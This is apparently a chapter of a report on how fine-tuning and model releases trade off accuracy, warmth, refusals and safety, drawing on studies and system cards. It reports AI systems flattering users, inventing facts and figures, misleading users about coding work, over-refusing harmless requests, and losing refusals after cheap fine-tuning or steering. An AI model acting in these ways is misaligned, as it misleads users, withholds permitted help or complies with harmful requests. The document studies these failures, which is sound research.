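### Training on unfamiliar facts

Scoring rules that reward guessing are one cause of hallucination, and the examples used in fine-tuning may be another. A labeller who writes a good answer may include a fact the model never learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning then trains the model to state something it has no basis for. Researchers had suspected for some time that this teaches models to make up facts.

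Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first asked the model a large set of short factual questions, repeating each one many times with ten different sets of worked examples. If the model never answered correctly, they classed the fact as unknown. They graded the other facts by how reliably the model produced them. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equal-sized sets containing different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

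| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Test accuracy, training stopped early | Test accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

The test questions covered facts other than those used in fine-tuning, so the last column reflects damage to what the model could already do. The copy trained for 50 passes on unknown facts correctly answered 55.8% of the questions that the original model had always answered correctly. With training stopped early, it correctly answered 95.6% of them.

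A simple formula described the results of all the mixtures well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives 40.6% if the model learns only the known half and 36.4% if it learns everything.

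The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping early left most of them unlearned and avoided most of the harm. Filtering the unknown facts out of the training set had the same benefit and barely changed accuracy at the early stopping point. For a developer who only wants to teach a style of answering, the extra errors are a side effect that can mostly be avoided. A company that wants the model to absorb new facts, such as the details of its own products, can't leave them out, but it could let the model look them up instead.

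Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers to short questions as a proxy for hallucination, and they did not train the model to say "I don't know". *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings by other researchers that suggest how the damage spreads. Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that when a fine-tuned model faces an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples in training. If so, using "I don't know" as the answer to those examples might teach the model to abstain rather than invent an answer. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

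### Warmth and accuracy

Fine-tuning can raise error rates even when it is meant to change only the tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer tone and told it to keep the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

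The warm versions made more mistakes on all four of the researchers' tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average effect for plain questions was 7.43 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user also stated a wrong belief.

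The researchers checked for other explanations. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 6.99 points. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics held up, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Error rates for these versions ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on such conversations does not by itself cause the warm models' higher error rates.

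Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a real trade-off between warmth and accuracy. They found it in models of very different sizes, and found a weaker effect when they only instructed the models to be warm. They suggest that warm human writing often avoids hard truths, so a model that becomes warmer also tends to avoid them.

That is a plausible cause, but the experiments don't establish a strict trade-off, because none of them tried to produce a version that was both warm and accurate. The researchers suggest rewarding both qualities during training or using examples of kind but honest disagreement, though they acknowledge that they don't know whether these methods would work. They also checked only 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals. If the rewriting softened some facts, better data would reduce the loss of accuracy.

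Many companies that build companion chatbots are likely to use simple fine-tuning of this kind, and the usual tests would give them little warning of the problem. The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a safety test would not have revealed it either.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In some earlier experiments, fine-tuning weakened models' refusals of harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model, both of which had been through safety training. Training on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow nearly any harmful instruction. Even common instruction data with no harmful purpose, such as the Alpaca and Dolly collections, weakened the models' safety, though less severely.

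Qi and colleagues offer two possible reasons why fine-tuning can make a model less safe. The model may forget its safety training as its weights change. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that training a model to comply with requests also makes it more likely to comply with harmful ones.

A later experiment allows a partial answer. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless commonsense questions in several ways, including ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They then sent each version two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and StrongReject, and used a separate safety model to classify the answers.

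| Version | Average accuracy on seven language tests | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 0.77% | 0.32% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.23% | 9.90% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.88% | 0.96% |

The paper gives an average of 56.15% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the seven scores it lists average 68.7%. The LoRA version was both more accurate and safer than the one from ordinary fine-tuning. Therefore, at least 6.4 points of the roughly 8.5-point rise in unsafe AdvBench answers were a side effect.

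The choice of examples probably matters too. Ibrahim and colleagues kept refusals in their fine-tuning data to avoid accidentally training them away, and their models still refused. They did not train a version without those examples, so we can't be certain the examples were the reason, but including some is an easy precaution.

### Truthfulness and refusal in the same components

Mahmoud and colleagues had set out to study a different conflict, between truthfulness and safety. Several techniques make a model more truthful by adjusting its internal signals while it writes. The researchers applied two of them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and both made the model more truthful but also made it answer more harmful requests.

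They then built a simpler version of the same intervention. They trained a tiny add-on to give wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which yielded a direction in the model's internal signals that leads towards false answers. Pushing the signals the opposite way should make the model more truthful. The next table gives the results on questions held back from training:

| Strength of the push towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
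|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Accuracy improves and safety declines only slightly up to a strength of 2. Beyond that, accuracy rises by a few more points, but safety collapses.

To find out why, the researchers looked at attention heads, the many small units in a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. They switched off each head $h$ in turn and measured how far the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer fell:

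$$C_h = \log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P_{-h}(\text{wrong})} - \log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P_{-h}(\text{right})}.$$

$P_{-h}$ is the probability with the head switched off. A positive $C_h$ means the head makes the wrong answer more likely. The researchers repeated the test with refusals and harmful answers, and found that the heads contributing to false answers overlapped noticeably with those contributing to refusals. An adjustment that weakens a shared head would reduce both false answers and refusals.

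The explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. Suppressing 20 of the shared heads made the model answer more harmful requests, but the researchers had chosen those heads partly because they supported refusal, so some increase was to be expected. A model that declines less often also attempts more questions, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy.

A model that answers more questions is not necessarily more truthful. The paper illustrates truthfulness with a reply to a loaded question about race and crime, in which the model gives official-looking rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model very probably made them up.

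Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a remedy. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's mixed internal signals into more distinct features, to isolate the features linked to refusal. At each step of fine-tuning, they remove the part of the update that would disturb those features:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi(g).$$

Here $g$ is the update that ordinary training would make, and $\Pi(g)$ is the part of that update along the refusal features. After being fine-tuned in this way on the commonsense questions, the model averaged 75.1% on the seven language tests. It gave unsafe answers to 0.58% of AdvBench requests and none of StrongReject's. On a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, it scored 36.5%, compared with 34.8% for the original model.

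The remedy improved accuracy on ordinary tasks by nearly 8 points without weakening refusals, which is good evidence that the loss in ordinary fine-tuning was avoidable. However, the remedy also used 200 harmful prompts that ordinary fine-tuning did not have. The evidence on truthfulness is weaker. The gain of 1.7 points on TruthfulQA amounts to about 14 questions and could be luck, and it is far smaller than the gains that came with the collapse in safety. These results therefore don't show that a large gain in truthfulness can leave refusals intact.

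### Helpfulness data and harmlessness data

The preference data can contain a conflict. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for instance by asking for help robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful one. Training then treated the chosen answer as the one to avoid.

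The researchers trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets of comparisons, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. A reward model trained on only one set scored much lower on the other than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned something that was wrong for the other set. A reward model trained only on ordinary tasks will favour the answer that does more of what the user asked, which is usually the wrong choice when the user asks for help with a crime such as robbery.

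Reward models trained on a mixture of the two sets did well on both. A trade-off is unavoidable for a single harmful request, such as one for help with a robbery, because the answer can't both help and refuse. Across many requests the conflict is milder, because a model can learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and treat them differently.

Larger models did this better. The researchers varied the weight $\lambda$ that training gave to harmlessness:

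$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmlessness}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

The way Anthropic collected the data also led early versions to answer every remotely sensitive message in the same exaggerated way, for instance by recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the worst answers, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a really good reply to a harmful request. The model could therefore get a high harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that", which was easy to learn. The researchers wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful, or to try to talk the user out of it. They partly corrected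 the fault by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer in future.

The excess caution was thus largely a side effect, and later work supports this interpretation. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards safe and useful alternatives, produced a version that was more helpful than a comparable refusal-trained model and safer on dual-use requests.

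### When training helps several measures at once

Anthropic's 2022 experiments also provided some of the best early evidence against a general conflict between measures. Preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered small models' scores on seven standard language tests, but it raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on all of them except TriviaQA, which measures factual recall. Training also improved the larger models' scores on TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with model size.

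The crowdworkers' instructions may have helped, since they said that lying isn't helpful and asked for answers that were both helpful and honest. The researchers also note that they collected their data with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones. But a smaller model can also do well on two measures at once. In Janiak and colleagues' comparison, direct preference optimisation gave a 7-billion-parameter model some of the best results on both factual accuracy and safety. Conflicts between measures can still occur in large models, as when warmth training made GPT-4o less accurate too.

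### Safety training that persists in agents

Researchers have continued to find that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, including in agents that search the web. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reviews this work. Plaut expected a similar result in agents that use many kinds of tools. He trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a second model simulates the tools. A judge gave each attempt separate safety and helpfulness scores from 0 to 3.

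In these tasks, the agent can usually act safely without refusing. In one, the user asks it to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without saying by how much. Before training, the Qwen model made up a dose and entered it in the record, which scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, which scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

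All four models acted too hastily at the start, so there was little safety to lose. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first and for helpfulness afterwards, using direct preference optimisation both times, and compared the results with versions trained for only one of the two:

$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}.$$

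If the version trained only for safety scored 2.5 on safety, the one trained only for helpfulness scored 1.5, and the one trained for safety and then helpfulness scored 2.34, 84% of the safety gain would have persisted. He found that average at both training strengths he tried. In the reverse order, only 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted at one strength and 4% at the other.

The result doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues, who tested whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. An agent that has learned to gather information before acting may keep most of that habit when trained to complete tasks, because the habit often helps it complete them. Another possible explanation is that Plaut's helpfulness training was weak, which he doubts but has not ruled out.

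He also found that, across all his training runs, versions that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. A straight line accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both goals at once did not avoid this trade-off, and the result fell on the same line.

The paper contains counterexamples to a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, even though these results look like one. An agent that uses its tools to find a safe approach and then acts can score 3 on both measures. GPT-5.1, whose attempts were among the training examples, scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. Before training, three of the four open models scored lower than GPT-5.1 on both measures, and the fourth, Phi 4, scored 2.69 for helpfulness but only 1.74 for safety. At least one model can clearly be both safe and helpful on these tasks, but it is less clear whether a model with 7 billion parameters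 can.

Plaut does not identify the cause, but suggests it could be the training method, a shortage of data or a basic interaction between the two goals. The data shortage is the easiest to test. He had far fewer usable pairs of examples for training on both goals together than for either alone, so repeating that run with many more would show whether the line marks a real limit for these models.

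## What happened between released versions

Experiments on fine-tuning can change one thing at a time, but a developer releasing a new version of a chatbot usually changes the training data, the reward and the instructions together, and sometimes the pretrained model too. Results from a release can therefore show that two measures diverged, but seldom why. They also show how the developer weighed the conflict between those measures when deciding whether to release the new version.

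### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI reported a week later that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it in a live test liked it. Some expert testers, who judge a version by talking to it, thought its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence it had against the good results, and it released the update.

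Users soon posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote. One said on Reddit that it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and said that releasing the new one had been the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy and said such problems could block a launch in future.

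OpenAI believes the new reward weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. But each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI could only suggest that the changes caused the problem in combination. The live test was poorly suited to detecting the problem because OpenAI evaluated the update partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used in training.

### o3 and o4-mini, April 2025

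In the same month OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Both were better than the earlier o1 at mathematics and programming. OpenAI also tested them on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly known facts concerning people, without access to the web. The first two rows below come from the system card, and the third follows from them if both rates are shares of all questions:

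| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucinations | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |

On this test, o4-mini gives fewer right answers and more wrong ones than o1. For every 100 questions, o3 gives 12 more right answers than o1 but also 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better model only if a wrong answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good.

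OpenAI released both models with these figures in the card. It attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since small models know fewer facts, and o3's to a tendency to make more claims overall, but said the cause needed more research. The explanation for o3 mostly restates the result and leaves open why o3 had become so much readier to answer. Training that rewards right answers without penalising wrong ones would have that effect, but it is a guess that o3 was trained this way. The tendency was reversible, since gpt-5-thinking-mini, released that August, abstained on half of SimpleQA.

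### Gemini 2.5 Flash, spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash as a preview in April 2025 to succeed Gemini 2.0 Flash. The new model reasoned better and followed instructions more closely, but Google later reported in its technical report that it did worse than 2.0 Flash on two automatic safety tests, by 4.1% for text prompts and 9.6% for prompts with an image. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* listed a decline in a recent Gemini model's safety results as one of that spring's causes for alarm, along with complaints that developers were releasing models too fast to test them properly.

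Google attributed part of the decline to false alarms by the automatic grader. It also acknowledged that the model sometimes produced forbidden content when a user explicitly asked for it, and that following instructions on sensitive topics can conflict with the safety policy. InstructGPT had the same fault in 2022, when it followed offensive instructions more faithfully than GPT-3 did. Google kept the model available and moved it to general release in June.

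It is unclear how much of the decline came from false alarms. Google also published the changes without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how many more answers broke the policy.

### GPT-5.5 Instant and its updates, spring 2026

OpenAI's 2026 updates to ChatGPT's everyday model left a fuller record. The PDF edition of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August release, gives results on the same difficult prompts for five successive versions. That makes the scores comparable. The first five rows show the share of answers that kept to the policy, and the last is a length-adjusted score out of 100:

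| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Self-harm, fixed prompts | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |
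| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | – | – | 55.0 |

OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 Instant as an advance on health questions. It scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant on all four versions of HealthBench, and its score on the clinicians' version rose from 32.9 to 38.4. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's monitors found a 71% drop over two months in the share of health answers with a possible factual problem, and that a panel of physicians preferred the model's answers to ones written by other physicians. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

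The same version broke the policy on gore in about 40% of its answers to the difficult prompts, compared with 19% for its predecessor. It also did worse on both kinds of sexual content. The May update fixed this, raising both scores well above those of GPT-5.3 Instant. The June update then greatly improved the self-harm score, but the score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.991 to 0.939.

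There are eight categories of fixed prompts in the adult tests and three of simulated conversations. Counting how many of the eleven rose or fell at each step gives a rough idea of how often a version improves on everything:

| Step | Higher | Lower | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to its May update | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| May update to June update | 7 | 3 | 1 |
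| June update to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 9 | 0 |

Some of these changes are tiny. The score for hate fell from 1.000 to 0.965 in June and then rose to 0.982, which would fit two failures and then one on a set of 57 prompts. The May update comes closest to improving on everything. Its only fall was from 0.996 to 0.981 on simulated mental-health conversations, and it gained in all six categories of tests for users under 18. But the card gives no health or factual results for it, so the safety gains may have come with losses in areas like these.

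OpenAI doesn't say what it changed in May and June. It built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the tests are more likely to cover faults OpenAI was working on than faults it hadn't noticed. Training aimed at those faults may explain part of the recovery in May.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026

On 6 August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for everyone else. It had tuned Sol for everyday chat, to give shorter answers, use less formatting and correct users more readily. A separate version of Sol remained in use for coding and office work.

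OpenAI's launch post, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), listed factual accuracy as a main improvement. On difficult financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. The system card adds two other sets of prompts. Sol's improvement is about 60% on all three sets, but Luna's is only about 30% on the two added ones. A free user who read the post could easily expect twice the improvement they would get on most factual questions.

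Sol also scored higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on all four versions of HealthBench, before and after adjustment for length. On the hardest questions, the adjusted score rose from 22.9 to 31.4.

The clearest loss was on self-harm. In this test, a program plays a user who presses the model over a long conversation and adapts to its replies. OpenAI reports that the share of the model's messages that followed the policy fell from 0.967 for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.901 for Sol. The share that broke the policy therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, a rise OpenAI calls statistically significant. Luna scored 0.911. The launch post has a section on safety and links to the card, but doesn't mention this result.

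OpenAI released the models because it had also run a live test, which showed no increase in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

The simulated and live results may disagree for several reasons. The simulation leaves out the protections ChatGPT has outside the model. Few real users press a chatbot as persistently as the simulated ones do, so a weakness that appears under pressure might rarely show up in ordinary use. The live test may also have missed failures. OpenAI doesn't describe how it recognised a bad response, and a reply that quietly encourages someone in distress is harder for a program to spot than a graphic description. The live result is reassuring about typical users, but it is weaker evidence about the small number of people the test is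 meant to protect, whose conversations resemble the simulated ones.

The comparison also depends on which predecessor is chosen. Sol's self-harm score of 0.901 is worse than the June update's, but better than GPT-5.5 Instant's at release or after its May update. If OpenAI had skipped the June update, Sol would have appeared to be an improvement.

OpenAI describes Sol as comparable to the June update except for gore, sexual content and simulated self-harm, because no other difference was statistically significant. Yet Sol scored lower in nine of the eleven categories. If each score were as likely to rise as to fall, nine or more would fall only about 3% of the time. The categories aren't independent, so this is suggestive at best, but several small declines can together indicate a real one even when none is significant alone.

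By contrast, Sol scored higher than the June update in five of the six categories of tests for users under 18. The score rose from 0.635 to 0.808 on eating disorders, and from 0.725 to 0.865 on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI had trained the model on additional safety data for teenagers, so it may have improved most where OpenAI had put in the most work.

### GPT-6 Luna, 7 October 2026

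Two months later, GPT-6 came to ChatGPT. Paying users got GPT-6 Sol from 7 October, and free users got GPT-6 Luna a day later. The new models could answer with charts, forms and other interactive elements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'* reports that OpenAI also claimed GPT-6 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially those spread over several turns, and was better at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

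Luna also made fewer factual errors than the August model it replaced. This follows from Infobae's account of a later update, which had higher error rates than those of 7 October but lower rates than those of GPT-5.6 Luna.

On health, the direction depends on the measure. The August column below comes from OpenAI's August card, and the October figures from Infobae:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
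|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Average length in characters | 1,567 | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The lengths are for the main HealthBench test. The October answers were more than twice as long as the August ones, so the adjustment for length decides the comparison. If OpenAI used the same penalty in October as in August (2.99 points for every 500 characters), the original score on 7 October was about

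$$50.4 + 2.99 \cdot \frac{3361 - 2000}{500} \approx 58.5.$$

GPT-5.6 Luna's original score was 50.7. Luna's score therefore rose by almost 8 points without the adjustment and fell by about 3 with it. But the scores come from different system cards, so small differences between August and October mean little.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna even though its results on safety tests for users under 18 reportedly fell. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers those tests in a separate section.

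How much such a fall means depends on the size of the test, which can be estimated from the August results. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Sol and the GPT-5.5 versions in the under-18 tests, even though Sol led the June update by 17 points on eating disorders. If OpenAI applied the usual 95% threshold to each category separately, the eating disorders category had at most about 50 independent prompts. A test that small would miss quite large changes in either direction. If OpenAI used similar tests in October, a fall of a few points could be chance, and so could the August gains.

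### GPT-6 Luna, 29 October 2026

Three weeks later OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna again. In its release notes it promised more concise answers and less "overly flattering language", as Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports. The change reached free users, logged-out users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only after using up their GPT-6 message allowance. Two weeks earlier, Arizona's attorney general had sued OpenAI, accusing it of concealing features that made ChatGPT extraordinarily accommodating to keep people using it.

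The answers did get shorter, by about 12% on HealthBench. It is harder to tell how much less flattering they became. Infobae cites a complaint by Mixed, an AI news site, that OpenAI's note contained neither sample conversations nor comparative results on flattery. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in place when it released an update in April 2025, and eighteen months later it announced a reduction in sycophancy without publishing a measurement of it.

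The measurements OpenAI did publish were mostly unfavourable. It issued an addendum to the model's system card, listed on its *Deployment safety* page as the October 29 update. According to Infobae, the addendum shows higher factual error rates than on 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures. OpenAI showed these rates in a chart but gave no figures in the text. All four HealthBench scores fell, and the score on MentalHealthBench, a test of how the model handles mental-health situations, fell from 51.7 to 48.7. With a standard error of about 1 point for each version, a 3-point fall is a little larger than chance would usually produce.

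Shorter answers don't explain the factual errors. The six measures are presumably the three prompt sets of the August card, each scored by claim and by answer. Other things being equal, cutting 12% of the claims should make an answer less likely to contain an error. If an answer had 20 claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, the cut would lower the risk from 33% to 30%. For the risk to rise instead, the share of false claims must have grown noticeably, in this example from 2% to more than about 2.3%.

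Shorter answers explain only part of the health results. Luna's original HealthBench score fell by 4.5 points, from about 58.5 to 54.0. Adjusting for length with the August penalty reduces the loss to 2.2 points, and the average effect of length can't explain that remaining loss.

OpenAI released the update anyway and kept the safeguards it had used on 7 October. It may have thought fewer errors than in August was good enough. The cause is unknown, and based on Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with warm and cold versions, one might have expected a less flattering version to do as well or better. But OpenAI may have changed more than the tone.

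### Versions that improved together

Some releases improved on several measures at once, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It resisted jailbreaks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, was less likely to refuse harmless requests, and hallucinated less, though OpenAI changed the published hallucination figures. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that it first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day OpenAI changed the rates to 2% and 9.4%, and it afterwards went back to the first pair. The reduction is 66% by the first pair and 79% by the second. Three weeks after launch, OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench scores in the system card because it had misconfigured the test. The published size of an improvement can therefore change after launch.

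GPT-6 Sol, the mid-sized model that followed later in September, made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on conversations in which users had flagged an error. It also did better on tests of whether it misled users about its coding work. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that the model's answers were slightly shorter and, by OpenAI's account, kept their substance. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained the two models with methods similar to those it used for Astra.

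Anthropic reported a similar result in March 2024, when it released Claude 3. It sorted answers to difficult factual questions into right, wrong and admissions of uncertainty. The largest model, Claude 3 Opus, gave twice as many right answers as Claude 2.1, and fewer wrong ones. Because Anthropic counted admissions of uncertainty separately, readers could tell that Opus had not cut its errors merely by answering fewer questions. Anthropic also said the Claude 3 models were much less likely to refuse harmless requests, a common complaint about its earlier models.

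These were all new models, which may know more and judge requests better than the ones they replaced. More knowledge can raise accuracy and reduce errors at the same time, whereas fine-tuning leaves what a model knows roughly unchanged. That may be why two of the clearest conflicts, GPT-4o in April 2025 and Luna on 29 October 2026, came from changes to an existing model's manner. However, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were new models with losses, and some updates bring a gain with no known loss. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI changed how GPT-5 responded to people in distress, with advice from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what OpenAI wanted. This was the behaviour OpenAI set out to improve, so it was the most likely to show a gain.

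The number of published regressions also doesn't show whose models get worse most often, because a developer that follows one model through five versions and publishes results for every category will report more declines than one that publishes a few favourable comparisons.

### Invented references and flattery

Over a longer period, some weaknesses have shrunk and others have persisted. A Stanford study from 2026 reportedly found that invented references, once the best-known fault of chatbots, had become rare, while sycophancy had grown.

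The finding about references fits Fan and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.2 on research questions. Web search removed most of the model's faulty references, but the sources it cited still did not support many of its claims.

Another Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, measured sycophancy. According to Tom's Guide, the researchers gave 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, dilemmas from people's personal lives. The models sided with the person asking 49% more often than human respondents did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. The study compares models with people at one time, so it can't show whether sycophancy has grown, but the participants' preference suggests why it might. Users complain about citations to papers that don't exist, which a program can also check for, but they are much less likely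 to complain about an answer that takes their side. A developer that trains on users' approval will therefore tend to reinforce sycophancy.

### The cases by measure

Each entry compares a version with the one it replaced, or with the earlier model named in the first column. A dash means no result is known for that measure.

| Version | Usefulness and approval | Factual errors | Safety and sycophancy | Developer's decision |
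|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (against Claude 2.1) | Twice as many right answers, fewer needless refusals | Fewer | – | Released |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users in the live test liked it | – | More sycophantic, with no test to detect it | Withdrawn within days |
| o3, April 2025 (against o1) | More right answers on PersonQA | 33%, up from 16% | – | Released |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, spring 2025 | Followed instructions better | – | Worse on text and image tests | Kept available |
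| GPT-5, October 2025 update | – | – | 65–80% fewer poor responses to distress | Released |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 2026 (against GPT-5.3 Instant) | Better on health | Fewer flagged in health answers | Worse on gore and sexual content | Released, then updated in May and June |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 update | – | – | Better in 9 of 11 adult categories, worse in 1 | Released |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | – | – | Much better on self-harm, worse on sexual content | Released |
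| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Better on health | About 60% fewer | Worse on simulated self-harm, gore and sexual content | Released with an added filter for sexual content |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (against GPT-5.6 Sol) | Fewer needless refusals | About two-thirds fewer | Better against jailbreaks | Released |
| GPT-6 Sol, September 2026 | Slightly shorter answers | About half as many | Better on tests of misleading claims | Released |
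| GPT-6 Luna, 7 October 2026 | Mixed on health | Fewer | Reported declines for users under 18 | Released |
| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October 2026 | Shorter answers, worse on health | More on all six measures | Meant to flatter less, with no published measurement | Released |

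## What a composite score loses and when it is enough

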